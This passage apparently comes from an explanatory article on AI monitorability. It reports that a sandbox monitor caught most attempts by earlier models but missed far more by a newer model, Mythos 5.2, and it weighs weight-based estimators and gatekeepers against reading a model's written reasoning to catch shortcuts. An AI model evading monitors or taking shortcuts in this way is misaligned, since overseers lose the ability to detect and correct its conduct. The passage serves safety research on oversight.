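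Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these figures, that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected. This matters most for guarantees against an adversary with limited powers. Such a guarantee might assume that the monitor catches 85% of attempts, which was true in this sandbox for every model AISI had tested before Mythos 5.2. For Mythos 5.2, the monitor would have missed about three times as many attempts as the guarantee allowed. A developer who relies on such a limit has to measure it again for each new model and leave a margin for abilities the test failed to bring out.

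These results strengthen the case for ARC's approach, because its estimators would work from a network's weights and wouldn't need the model to write anything down. A gatekeeper that checks each action against a world model doesn't depend on written reasoning either. But neither method works yet for a general-purpose model, whereas developers can already read such a model's reasoning. Even a monitor that misses a third of shortcuts gives them some chance of discovering that another of their assumptions is false.
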